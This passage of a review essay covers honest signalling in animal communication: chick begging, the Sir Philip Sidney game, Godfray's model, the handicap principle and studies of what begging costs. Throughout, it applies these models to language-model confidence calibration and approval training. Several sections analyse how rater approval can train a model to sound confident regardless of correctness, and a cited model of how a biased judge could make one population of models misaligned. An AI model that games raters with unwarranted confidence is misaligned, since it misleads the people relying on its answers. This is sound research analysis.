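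Parejo-Pulido and colleagues found some sign of active choice in the way pied flycatcher mothers combined several cues. Parents of both sexes tested chicks in 17% of visits, by putting food into a chick's mouth and taking it back. After testing a chick, a mother was more likely to feed it if it had gone longer without food, which suggests that she was assessing hunger. But she was also more likely to feed it if it was heavy, which would not obviously follow from a preference for needier chicks.

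The blue tit experiment provides some evidence for scramble competition. When the hungry chicks returned to the nest, their siblings also begged for longer but received no more food than before. The researchers had not deprived these siblings of food in the same way, so their begging seems to have reflected the competition they faced as well as their own hunger. But the parents fed mostly the hungry pair, so the experiment does not rule out parental choice.

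Begging carries the same amount of information under either explanation. Which explanation is correct matters when begging becomes less reliable, because a parent that assesses its chicks can look for better evidence, whereas one that responds to the strongest stimulus will keep rewarding it. Comparisons by human raters are similarly ambiguous, because a rater who checked two answers and a rater who picked the more impressive one may well record the same preference.

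### Confidence and correctness in model answers

When a model answers a question, the hidden state is often whether the answer is correct, and one signal of that is how confident the answer sounds. Researchers can test this signal by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The numbers are well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated but uninformative. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. If it is right 70% of the time and gives "70%" after every answer, the number doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, which makes this a case of full pooling. A model that gives "99%" when it is right and "95%"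 when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a reader who knew this pattern could separate its answers perfectly. In the same way, a parent could correct for a chick that always demanded four times too much.

Small models can come close to pooling at the top of the confidence scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. A model that pools may still have some information about its own errors. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B put its correct answers and many of its wrong ones in the same "high" category. Further training moved errors from "high" to "low" without just lowering confidence across the board.

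Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities for their answers were the best calibrated, followed by measures based on how consistently a model answered and confidence expressed in words. Confidence stated as a number was the worst calibrated. Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages.

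*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found a similar gap in African languages across seven models. On one set of exam-style questions, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, compared with 43 for internal probabilities. In English the two were about equally well calibrated, but stated confidence was still worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so it left out some of the information in the internal probabilities.

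The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant does not fully explain this. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made internal probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of stated confidence.

An invented example shows how useful a weak signal of correctness could be. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and sounds certain in 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Its tone removes about 4% of a reader's uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. A reader who checks only the 95 hesitant answers will find 60 errors, about twice as many as in 95 answers chosen at random, but will miss the 240 errors among the answers that sounded certain.

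A starling parent can compare several chicks side by side, and if it feeds the wrong one, it will soon return with more food. A rater comparing two answers is in a similar position. A person using the model has a harder task, because they often have a single answer and must decide whether to rely on it. They need to know how reliable that answer is, not just how it ranks against others.

### What honesty means for an output

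Here, a signal counts as honest if it varies with the hidden state enough for the receiver to gain by responding to it. The tone in the example only just meets this standard, because a reader does better using it to decide what to check than ignoring it. The tone of a policy that sounded equally certain about everything would not meet it, even if the policy had no beliefs and nothing in its training was meant to mislead anyone.

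This kind of honesty is a property of a pattern of outputs, so it cannot be judged from a single answer. Whether the confidence of a correct answer is an honest signal depends on how the policy writes when it is wrong. It also depends on which hidden state the reader cares about. A model's tone could match its internal probabilities exactly and still be a poor guide to the truth if those probabilities were unreliable.

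## When honest signalling is stable: two models of begging

A chick that would gain from extra food has a reason to beg for it, whether or not feeding it would benefit the parent. Two models from 1991 give conditions under which the chick does best to beg honestly. John Maynard Smith's model has two states of need and a single signal, while in Charles Godfray's both need and begging vary continuously. Both build on the handicap principle, Amotz Zahavi's claim that signals are honest because producing them puts the signaller at a disadvantage.

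### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Maynard Smith named his game after Sir Philip Sidney, an Elizabethan statesman who was wounded in battle and gave his water to another soldier whose need was greater. In the begging version, a parent has one item of food, which it can eat or give to its chick. The chick is either needy or healthy, and it can call or stay silent. The parent can hear a call but cannot see the chick's state.

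Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, analyse an additive form of the game, in which a call takes the same amount from any chick's fitness, whether or not the parent responds. The game has five quantities:

- *a*: what the food adds to a needy chick's fitness
- *b*: what it adds to a healthy chick's fitness, which is less than *a*
- *d*: what the parent loses by giving the food away
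- *c*: what a call costs the chick
- *r*: the relatedness between parent and chick

Each party counts the other's gains and losses at *r* times their size. The parent therefore does best to feed needy chicks and not healthy ones if

*ra* > *d* > *rb*.

Now suppose that the parent feeds only chicks that call. By calling, a needy chick gains *a*, pays *c* and imposes a loss on its parent that it counts as *rd*. It does best to call if *a* − *rd* is greater than *c*. A healthy chick does best to stay silent if *b* − *rd* is less than *c*. Calling is therefore honest when

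*b* − *rd* < *c* < *a* − *rd*.

With *r* = 1/2, *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2, feeding a needy chick is worth 0.4 to the parent, more than the 0.2 it gives up, but feeding a healthy one is worth only 0.15. For honest signalling to be stable, the call has to lower the chick's fitness by between 0.2 and 0.7.

| Cost of a call | Needy chick's net gain from calling | Healthy chick's net gain from calling | Who calls |
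|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Both |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Only the needy chick |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | Neither |

Calling harms both chicks equally, but the food is worth more to the needy one, so only that chick gains enough to call. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues call this a differential benefits model in *Honest signalling made simple*. Their example is begging that takes little energy but attracts predators, which may be about equally dangerous for hungry and full chicks.

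### When honesty costs nothing

If *b* is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the lower limit on *c* falls below zero, so signalling can be honest even when *c* is zero. A healthy chick would gain 0.05 from the food but count its parent's loss as 0.1, so it prefers the parent to keep the food.

With these values of *r* and *d*, a chick wants the food if it would gain more than *rd* = 0.1, and the parent wants to give it if the chick would gain more than *d*/*r* = 0.4. They disagree only about chicks whose gain is between 0.1 and 0.4. The gap narrows as relatedness rises and disappears if parent and chick are clones. Relatedness is one source of shared interest. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that the game applies equally to a mated pair, in which each has a stake in the other's survival.

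A free signal can work even when some chicks fall within the gap. Suppose that chicks' gains from food are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and that those who would gain more than 0.1 call. Callers gain 0.5 on average, so the parent does best to feed them all. The other chicks stay silent, and neither they nor the parent want them to have the food. Nobody can do better by acting differently. Without signals, the parent would feed every chick, and both sides would do worse.

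The conflict remains in this example. The parent still feeds chicks with gains between 0.1 and 0.4, which it would refuse to feed if it could identify them. The free call is a case of partial pooling. Kane and Zollman credit a 1998 paper, *Talk is cheap*, with showing that such equilibria exist in a version of the Sidney game with more than two states of need.

### When honesty costs too much

Honest signalling can be stable and still leave the parent worse off than if no chick ever called. Suppose that one chick in ten is needy, with *b* back at 0.3. Without signals, the average chick would gain 0.35 from food. That is worth 0.175 to the parent, which is less than the parent gains by keeping the food, so it doesn't feed the chick. Honest calls let the parent feed only the needy tenth. Each of those meals is worth a net 0.2 to the parent before the call is counted, but the parent also counts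 half the cost of the call because its own chick bears that cost. The parent therefore loses overall if the call costs more than 0.4, even though calls that cost between 0.4 and 0.7 are honest and benefit the chicks.

When need is more common, honest signalling can leave both parent and chick worse off than no signalling. If half the chicks are needy, a parent without signals does best to feed every chick. Average fitness, including each party's share in the other's, is then 1.3 for the parent and 1.4 for the chick. Under honest signalling, these fall to 1.275 and 1.2, even if calling reduces a chick's own fitness by only 0.2, the minimum needed to keep signals honest. In this example, signalling at that minimum leaves both worse off once more than a third of chicks are needy.

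Bergstrom and Lachmann explain how honest begging can do more harm than good. The minimum loss of fitness needed to keep begging honest depends on what a healthy chick would gain by lying, however rare healthy chicks are. The benefit depends on how often the information changes what the parent does. If nearly every chick is needy, the signal rarely prevents a wasted meal, but each needy chick still has to lose enough fitness by begging to distinguish itself from a healthy one.

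Neither side can escape this by changing its behaviour alone. A parent that expects calls takes silence as a sign of health, so a needy chick that stops calling goes hungry. A parent that stopped responding could no longer feed only the needy chicks, and calling would still reduce their fitness.

Bergstrom and Lachmann found the same problem in a version of the game by Johnstone and Grafen (1992), in which the condition of both parties varies evenly from 0 to 1. Without a signal, a parent in good condition can still guess that the chick needs the food more than the parent does. Both parties do better with this guesswork than with costly signalling when their relatedness is below about 0.82. Compared with never giving food away, guesswork improves the parent's fitness three times as much as signalling does for a parent and chick with a relatedness of 1/2.

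A rare type of chick can also make all the others lose more fitness by signalling, because the signal has to deter the rare type from cheating too. Bergstrom and Lachmann expected the common types in that case to use a signal that reduces their fitness less and let the rare type cheat. This leads to the partial pooling equilibria that Lachmann and Bergstrom studied the following year.

### Godfray's model: begging that rises with need

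In Godfray's model, a parent divides its resources between the present chick and its own future reproduction. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, restate the model with his formulas. A chick in condition *q* that receives an amount of food *z* has fitness

1 − e^(−*qz*),

so a chick with a high *q* does well on little food. Each unit of food costs the parent 0.08 in future reproduction. The relatedness between parent and chick is 1/2, as is that between the chick and its future siblings.

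The parent loses 0.08 in fitness for each unit of food it gives and counts the chick's gains at half their size, so it does best to stop feeding when another unit would add less than 0.16 to the chick's fitness. The chick counts the parent's loss at half its size, or 0.04, so it would like to keep eating until another unit adds less than that. Begging can remove this disagreement if it lowers the chick's fitness by 0.12 for every extra unit of food it brings. The chick then also does best to stop at 0.16.

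The table applies these formulas to four chicks. It takes the chick with *q* = 3 as the least needy, so that chick does not have to beg.

| Condition *q* | Food the parent gives | Food the chick would choose if begging were free | Cost of begging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.28 | 5.05 | 0.16 |

Begging rises with need because, at these amounts of food, another mouthful is worth more to a chick in worse condition. If the chick with *q* = 3 begged as much as the one with *q* = 1, the extra food would add 0.05 to its own fitness, but the begging would reduce that fitness by 0.10, and its siblings' loss would count for a further 0.03. For the chick with *q* = 1, the same extra food adds 0.22, well above the combined loss of 0.13.

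Much of this depends on the assumption that food is worth more to chicks in worse condition. In Godfray's formula, that stops being true for the weakest chicks. When a chick's condition, *q*, is below about 0.43, the best amount of food for the parent to give falls as condition worsens, because food does the chick too little good. A starving chick is then hungrier but has less need in the evolutionary sense, and the model no longer predicts that it will beg more.

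The model also assumes that a given level of begging costs every chick the same. Számadó and colleagues show that if this cost can vary with a chick's condition, honest begging no longer has a single possible cost. For example, begging could cost each chick three quarters of what it gains from the extra food. The chicks would get the same meals, but the cost to the one with *q* = 1 would be 0.16 instead of 0.10. Combinations of the two cost rules also work, and in some of them the cost is negative, so begging itself benefits the chick. Measuring the cost of begging, on which studies disagree, therefore cannot test the theory unless researchers also know how that cost varies with condition.

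### Would honest begging evolve?

Godfray's model has an equilibrium with honest begging, provided that begging reduces the chick's fitness, as Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Lachmann note in *Role of begging and sibling competition* (2001). But a population will not necessarily reach that equilibrium. Huttegger and Zollman argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that biologists have often treated an explanation of why honest signalling would persist as if it also explained how it arose.

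They address the second question with replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy becomes more common when it does better than the population average. In the Sidney game with a conflict of interest, populations were more likely to end up without communication than with honest signalling. In some cases, fewer than 20% of random starting populations reached honest signalling. Even when parent and chick were clones and had no conflict, some populations developed no signal, especially if nearly all chicks were needy or nearly all were healthy.

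Kane and Zollman checked whether this depended on the choice of numbers. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest signalling was an equilibrium, and ran each from 1,000 starting populations for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, very few starting populations reached honest signalling. It evolved more often when the signal's cost was low, so a cost well above the minimum needed to keep signalling honest makes honest signalling less likely to evolve.

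### Partly honest signals

When calling reduces a chick's fitness too little to ensure full honesty, a hybrid equilibrium is possible in which healthy chicks call some of the time. The example with one needy chick in ten illustrates this if calling reduces fitness by 0.1, half the minimum needed for honesty.

If only needy chicks called, the parent would feed every caller, and healthy chicks would benefit from calling too. But if every chick called, the parent would do best to feed none, and no chick would benefit from calling. They reach an equilibrium when healthy chicks call four times in nine and the parent feeds callers half the time. A healthy chick that calls then has a one in two chance of a net benefit of 0.2, so its expected benefit equals the cost of the call. A fifth of callers are needy, so the average caller gains 0.4 from food, which leaves the parent indifferent between feeding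 it and not.

Populations near this balance tend to circle it, as in the game of matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. When chicks beg more honestly, parents become more generous. That encourages cheating, which makes parents less generous again.

In this example, a call raises the probability that a chick is needy from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, yet the parent would do equally well by ignoring the calls. It would do better still if no chick called, since it shares the loss they cause. Only the needy chicks benefit. A signal can therefore be informative and persist without benefiting the receiver.

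In Kane and Zollman's simulations, hybrid signalling became hard to evolve only when calling barely reduced the caller's fitness. At that point the parent feeds so few callers that the outcome is close to having no signal. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner reports a similar pattern in Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers use qualifications to show employers their ability. Fully informative signalling was unlikely to emerge, but partly informative mixtures were important.

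### Doubts about Godfray's equilibrium

Godfray's model has its own stability problem. Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton (1998), in *Instability of signaling resolution models of parent-offspring conflict*, simulated the evolution of begging and feeding in the model, and populations that started at the honest equilibrium soon left it. The paper also describes a continuous series of equilibria between full signalling and none, in which chicks whose condition is above some threshold stay silent. Fitness was higher at the equilibria where fewer chicks signalled.

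Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, trained pairs of reinforcement learning agents on the Sidney game and got a similar result. The agents usually learned not to signal, and in most cases the donor gave the resource anyway. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported runs cover an agent that is always in need and one that never is. A donor that always meets the same state has nothing to learn from a signal, so it is unsurprising that the agents stopped sending one that reduced their reward.

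The evolutionary simulations have limits too. Kane and Zollman's model has no mutation or chance events, and it treats parents and chicks as separately evolving populations, although every parent was once a chick. Bergstrom and Bergstrom's sheep example showed that outcomes can depend heavily on how the two roles are inherited. Still, the results are evidence against a common inference from the handicap principle, that a costly enough signal is likely to be honest. The cost makes honesty possible, but other outcomes are often easier to reach and sometimes better for both sides.

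### The same game in approval training

The Sidney game also has implications for approval training. The derivation below extends the game and does not come from the biological papers.

The policy can stand in for the chick and a rater for the parent. Good answers correspond to needy chicks, because those are the ones the receiver wants to reward, and bad answers correspond to healthy chicks. The signal is some feature of the text, such as a confident tone. The developer can deduct a penalty *c* from the reward whenever the feature appears. The rater cannot tell whether an answer is right, and approves answers that have the feature.

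Approval is worth the same amount *V* to the policy whether the answer is good or bad, so *a* = *b* = *V*. For the feature to appear on good answers and not on bad ones, its cost would have to satisfy

*V* < *c* < *V*,

which is impossible. If *c* is below *V*, training favours the feature on every answer, and if *c* is above *V*, it favours the feature on none. No uniform cost can separate good answers from bad ones.

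Giving the policy a stake in the rater's welfare would help only if the stake differed between good and bad answers. In the Sidney game, *rd* lowers both limits by the same amount, so it cannot create a gap between them. Suppose a bad answer harms the reader by *L* and the reward includes a share *w* of that harm. Approval of a bad answer is then worth only *V* − *wL*, and any signalling cost between that and *V* would separate good answers from bad ones. But some evaluator has to identify the bad answers to deduct *wL* from them, and the rater in this example cannot.

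The remaining option is a signal that costs more to attach to a bad answer than to a good one. If it costs less than *V* on a good answer and more than *V* on a bad one, only good answers will carry it. In this respect, approval training is more like a peacock's display than like begging. Alan Grafen's model of the handicap principle assumed that every signaller gains equally from a given response, which, as Chisausky and colleagues point out, is why the model needed costs that differ between signallers. Begging doesn't need such cost differences because hungrier chicks benefit more from being fed.

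### How far the result applies

Raters can often tell something about whether an answer is right, so a feature can benefit right and wrong answers by different amounts. Suppose a confident tone raises the chance of approval from 60% to 90% for right answers, but only from 50% to 60% for wrong ones, because raters look harder at bold claims and catch some of the errors. If approval is worth 1, the tone gains 0.3 on a right answer and 0.1 on a wrong one, and any deduction between those amounts would make the tone worthwhile only on right answers. If raters check very little, confidence may help wrong answers more, since right answers have other qualities that win approval. A uniform deduction could then remove confidence from the right answers first. The impossibility applies to the part of quality that the rater cannot detect.

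The penalty in the standard RLHF objective also varies between answers, because it depends on what the original model would have written. If the original model tended to write hesitantly when it was wrong, a confident tone will be penalised more on those answers than on right ones.

This preserves some honesty, but less as the reward for confidence grows relative to the penalty. At the optimum of that objective, a bonus of *V* for a confident tone multiplies the odds of using that tone by e^(*V*/β), where β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the model originally sounded confident in 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

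| Bonus relative to penalty, *V*/β | Right answers that sound confident | Wrong answers that sound confident | Confident answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 82% |
| 2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 71% |

When the bonus is large, a reader can learn almost nothing from a confident tone beyond the model's overall accuracy. Hesitation is still a good sign of error, but the model hesitates on only 4% of its wrong answers, so a reader who relies on hesitation will miss the other 96%. In the terms of the Sidney game, the original model makes a confident tone more costly for wrong answers than for right ones, but a strong enough reward for confidence outweighs that difference.

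### An evolutionary model of RLHF

*An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) also applies replicator dynamics to approval training, but its game has no signals. Two populations of model instances meet in random pairs, and each instance is either aligned or misaligned. A judge divides one unit of reward between the two instances in a pair. If only one is aligned, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the judge's error rate, and the other receives *e*. If both are aligned or both are misaligned, an unbiased judge splits the reward about equally.

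Under such a judge, both populations become aligned. Against an aligned rival, an aligned instance gets 1/2 and a misaligned one gets *e*. Against a misaligned rival, an aligned instance gets 1 − *e* and a misaligned one gets 1/2. An aligned instance therefore gets more in both cases as long as *e* is below 1/2.

Mattsson concludes that a biased judge can instead train one of the populations to be misaligned. Let *u* be the disfavoured model's share when both models are aligned, and *v* its share when both are misaligned. If *u* is below *e*, the disfavoured model does better against an aligned rival by being misaligned. A stable split, with the disfavoured model misaligned and its rival aligned, also needs *v* to be above *e*, as when *e* = 0.05, *u* = 0.03 and *v* = 0.5. Mattsson states the result for *u* and *v* both below *e*, but the paper's payoffs then produce a matching-pennies cycle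 with no settled outcome.

The bias also has to be extreme. A judge who gives the favoured model 80% of the reward whenever the two behave alike still trains both to be aligned if the error rate is 5%. And the effect depends on the bias disappearing when the models behave differently, but a judge who disliked one model that much would probably mark down its misaligned answers too, removing its incentive to produce them.

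The more important difference from the Sidney game is that Mattsson's judge can see which answer is aligned, apart from occasional errors. As the error rate *e* approaches 1/2, the advantage of being aligned under an unbiased judge shrinks to zero. Mattsson notes that when both answers to a mathematics question are correct, a comparison cannot reinforce accuracy, so it will reinforce something else, such as brevity or an authoritative voice. The same happens when one answer is wrong and the judge cannot tell which.

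## Cost or trade-off: what deters exaggeration

Maynard Smith's and Godfray's models build on the handicap principle, the idea that signals are honest because they are costly. Zahavi proposed it in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train. He argued that the train reduces a male's chance of survival and so proves that the male is strong enough to bear it. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) quotes a later statement of the reasoning: "by wasting one proves conclusively that one has enough assets to waste". Zahavi extended the principle to human language, art and even signals between the cells of one body, according to *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history by Penn and Számadó (2020).

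Biologists were sceptical of Zahavi's idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of courtship. Males in the model give up some chance of survival to display more, and a weak male gives up more than a strong one for the same increase, so displays reveal quality. Grafen took this to confirm the idea and concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap".

The critics' main point is that this confuses what a signaller loses by signalling honestly with what it would lose by exaggerating. Grafen's model requires that a signaller would lose more than it gains by exaggerating, whereas Zahavi's principle says that honest signals themselves must be wasteful.

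### Honest signals that cost nothing

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) distinguishes cost from trade-off with a toy example in which an animal can display any level of quality up to its true level at no cost, but dies if it displays more. Every animal therefore displays its true quality, and receivers can rely on the displays. The penalty for exaggerating keeps signals honest even though no animal incurs it.

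Real costs are unlikely to jump from nothing to death, but honest signals can have almost no cost without such a jump. Lachmann and colleagues showed this by constructing smooth cost functions for both Grafen's and Godfray's models. The cost has to climb steeply just above the honest level. If it climbs more gently, honest signals cost more.

If the main cost of begging is the danger from predators, which may be similar for full and hungry chicks, the cost function cannot bend sharply at each chick's honest level, and the models predict that honest begging will be costly. They therefore do not imply that signals in nature should generally be free.

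Penalties imposed by other animals can rise more sharply when a signal exaggerates. Male sparrows have black throat patches that indicate how well they fight. The patches take few resources to grow, but other sparrows attack a bird whose patch overstates its strength. A rival can test that strength by coming closer or starting a fight. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way, because it shows only later in the survival and fertility of his young, so Lachmann and colleagues expect that the train itself must burden the male to be a reliable signal. If rivals often misread the patches, steep social penalties also draw honest sparrows into harmful fights.

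Repeated interaction may also allow honest signalling at low cost. The model in *Cheap talk when interests conflict* shows that low-cost signals can evolve between individuals with opposed interests if they meet repeatedly.

### The three parts of a trade-off function

In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) worked out the general form a cost must take to keep signals honest. They call it a trade-off function because its value can be a gain as well as a loss.

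For a begging chick, let *z* be the amount of food it asks for, *B* the benefit it gets from that food, and *ẑ* the amount that the parent does best to give a chick in that condition. Asking for *z* also changes the chick's fitness by *T*. If the two effects simply add, honest begging is stable when, close to *ẑ*,

*T* = *D* − *B*′(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″ + ε)(*z* − *ẑ*)².

Here *B*′ and *B*″ are the first and second derivatives of the benefit at *ẑ*, and ε is any positive number. The terms have the following meanings:

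- *D* is the cost at equilibrium, or what honest begging does to the chick's fitness. It is negative if begging harms the chick, zero if begging is free, and positive if the chick benefits from begging itself.
- The middle term fixes the equilibrium path, which is the set of honest requests for chicks in every condition. It cancels the slope of the benefit at *ẑ*, so the chick has no incentive to move a little way in either direction.
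- The last term is the stability condition. It ensures that fitness falls on both sides of *ẑ*, which makes the honest request the best one nearby and not the worst.

Adding *B* and *T* gives the chick's total fitness:

*B*(*ẑ*) + *D* − ε(*z* − *ẑ*)².

*D* is the same whatever the chick asks for, so it raises or lowers the chick's fitness but cannot change which request is best.

In Godfray's model, for example, the parent does best to give a chick in condition *q* = 1 about 1.83 units of food. Suppose each extra unit the chick asks for lowers its fitness by 0.12, as in the original model, but honest begging can have different effects on fitness. The figures below also include the chick's stake in its parent's future young.

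| Effect of honest begging on fitness | Fitness if the chick begs honestly | Fitness if it asks for one more unit | Loss from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 (costly) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0 (free) | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| +0.05 (beneficial) | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The chick loses the same amount by exaggerating in every row. Costly begging makes it worse off without making it any more honest.

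However, honest begging can be free only if the same display affects different chicks differently, which Godfray's model does not allow. The chick with *q* = 1 must be able to ask for 1.83 units at no cost, while a chick in better condition, with *q* = 3, must lose 0.10 by making the same request. Theorists who model costly signalling also usually assume that more intense signals cost more, and that the signallers with least to signal stay silent at no cost. Together these assumptions make the cost of honest signals positive. Számadó and colleagues argue that Grafen mistook a consequence of such assumptions for a general law.

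*D* and stability are less separate when fitness effects multiply, as when a display improves a male's mating success but reduces his chance of living to mate. Stability then requires the percentage changes to match, so if slightly more display would raise mating success by 1%, it must lower survival by 1%. The absolute loss this requires depends on an honest signaller's chance of survival, so *D* appears in all three terms of the formula. The paper's abstract describes cost and stability as independent in both types of model, but its derivation supports this only for the additive type. Honest signals can still be cost-free or beneficial in both.

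The method also works backwards from an honest outcome to the trade-offs that would sustain it. This refutes the claim that honesty requires waste, but it does not show that any particular animal faces such a trade-off.

### Deception when everyone faces the same trade-off

The 2025 paper by Számadó and colleagues builds a general theory on these results. They define a trade-off as a relation in which more of one thing means less of another, so a cost is only one side of a trade-off. For signals to be honest when interests conflict, signallers in different states must face different trade-offs, so that each does best with a different signal. Signallers can differ in what they lose, as in Grafen's model, or in what they gain, as in Godfray's.

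If all signallers face the same trade-off, they have the same best signal, and a receiver cannot tell them apart. The theory explains deception this way. When an edible butterfly faces the same trade-off as a toxic species in growing a warning pattern, both will carry it. Deception can also be dangerous to the signaller. Some birds feign a broken wing, which draws a predator towards them, and the display persists because its benefits outweigh the danger.

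Trade-offs can also disappear during an animal's life. An animal that is about to die has little future survival to protect, so it may gain by courting as if it were in good condition. Many studies have found such last-minute investment, though others have not.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) tested whether costs or trade-offs keep signals honest in an experiment with people. The researchers randomly assigned players to be high-quality signallers, low-quality signallers or receivers. A signaller sent a weak or strong signal to request a resource, and the receiver gave it or refused. The researchers tested every combination of two variables. The strong signal cost high-quality players something, cost them nothing or earned them a payment, and switching from the weak signal to the strong one cost nothing, cost everyone the same or cost low-quality players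 more.

Számadó and colleagues report that players signalled honestly when switching to the strong signal cost low-quality players more than high-quality ones, even if high-quality players made money from it. When signals were costly but lacked that difference, players did not signal honestly. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, the result shows how people respond to such trade-offs, but not which ones animals face. Identifying those trade-offs is also the hard part of applying the theory in the field. Two species that share a signal may face different trade-offs, so a test has to measure gains and losses for each.

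### A defence of costly signalling

Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry defended costly signalling theory in 2014 by interpreting it more broadly. They wrote that its fundamental aspect is the potential cost of faking a signal. On that reading, the theory covers honest signals that cost almost nothing, including those that stay honest because other animals punish cheats. Lachmann and colleagues had used similar language themselves, attributing honesty without cost to a "Zahavian mechanism".

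Much of this dispute is about words, since both sides agree that signallers are honest when exaggerating would leave them worse off. But the critics also make the substantive point that a full chick may beg less because it would gain little from the food, even if begging costs it no more than it costs a hungry chick. Calling this a cost of faking leaves out the benefit of the food, which is what differs between the two chicks.

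The broader definition still does not support Zahavi's claim that honest signals must be wasteful, but the critics' evidence against it varies in quality. For example, they cite a finding that peacocks with longer trains take off faster. But stronger males may both grow longer trains and fly better, in which case the train could still be a burden. Számadó and colleagues make this kind of argument themselves to explain why animals with large ornaments often live longer.

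### What begging costs a chick

The handicap principle and Godfray's original model both predict that begging should do chicks some harm. In early measurements, begging raised metabolic rate by 8% in European starlings and 42% in tree swallows, which many biologists took as a sign that it takes little energy. But growing chicks put only 13 to 28% of their energy into growth, so diverting even a little of it to begging could affect how they grow. Later researchers therefore looked for harm to the chicks, typically by making some beg longer than other, similar chicks and giving them all the same amount of food.

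Kilner reported in 2001 that hard begging impaired the growth of captive canary chicks. *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs* (Moreno-Rueda and Redondo, 2012) compared this result with those of other growth experiments. Canary, magpie and southern shrike chicks that begged more grew less, with effects of 0.81 to 0.98 standard deviations. In house sparrows, ring doves and tree swallows, the effects were only 0.06 to 0.19.

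They ran their own experiment to see whether extra food would make up for the harm. They took three shrike chicks of similar weight from each of eight nests, 24 in all, and tested them for a day. One chick in each trio was fed as soon as it gaped, so it begged for only about 2 seconds an hour. The other two had to beg for about 30 seconds an hour, and one of these received roughly 30% more food than the other.

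The researchers measured immune response by injecting a harmless plant protein into the skin of the wing and recording how much it swelled. The swelling averaged 1.13 mm in chicks that begged little, 0.73 mm in those that begged more on normal food, and 0.77 mm in those that begged more on extra food. The extra food improved growth but did not restore the immune response. On normal food, begging more had no clear effect on growth, although it had reduced growth in an earlier shrike experiment. The chicks in that experiment ate puppy food and these ate boiled egg, so begging may reduce growth only when the diet is poor.

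Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues suspected that short experiments were missing some of the harm from begging, so they studied 81 house sparrow chicks from 21 nests for five days (*A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging*, 2014). Half begged for 360 seconds an hour and the rest for less than 10 seconds. The chicks that begged more had a weaker immune response after six hours, and the gap was larger in a second test that began on the fourth day. Body condition began to differ only after 48 hours, which could explain why two shorter studies of the same species had found no effect on growth. The chicks that begged more also used more energy over the whole experiment, though the difference was not significant in any single session.

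*Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough search for harm, and it found none. The researchers tested pairs of spotless starling chicks from 29 nests for two days. One chick in each pair begged for an average of 97 seconds an hour and the other for 27, compared with 59 in wild broods. The researchers measured body weight, a stress hormone, seven aspects of immunity and five of oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells. None of these 14 measures differed significantly between the two groups.

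| Study | Species and number of chicks | Begging per hour, high and low groups | Length | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno-Rueda and Redondo | Southern shrike, 24 | 30 s and 2 s | 1 day | Immune response about a third weaker |
| Soler and colleagues | House sparrow, 81 | 360 s and under 10 s | 5 days | Weaker immune response, poorer condition, higher energy use |
| Parejo-Pulido and colleagues | Spotless starling, 58 | 97 s and 27 s | 2 days | None significant |

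Parejo-Pulido and colleagues think stress may account for the earlier findings. Researchers had usually made chicks beg longer by whistling at them or prodding them more often, which may have raised their stress hormones, and these can suppress immunity. In the sparrow experiment, the hard-begging chicks faced six bouts of stimulation an hour and the others two. The starling pairs travelled to each session together and heard the same recorded calls, and their stress hormone levels did not differ.

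They also point out that most earlier reports do not say whether the person measuring the skin knew which chicks had begged more. Such knowledge cannot explain the shrike result, because the person who measured those chicks did not have it.

The starling result also has limits. The experiment ended at about the point when the sparrows' condition had begun to suffer, and the difference in begging between its groups was only a fifth as large as in the sparrow study. The researchers treated an effect as absent if its confidence interval included zero, but an interval that includes zero can also include some harm. Their best estimate for the skin test was 0.12 mm less swelling in the chicks that begged more, with an interval from 0.27 mm less to 0.03 mm more. Together, the studies suggest that moderate begging does a well-fed chick little harm over a day or two. It is still unclear whether days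 of hard begging weaken chicks or whether the handling does.

### Why a low cost does not refute honesty

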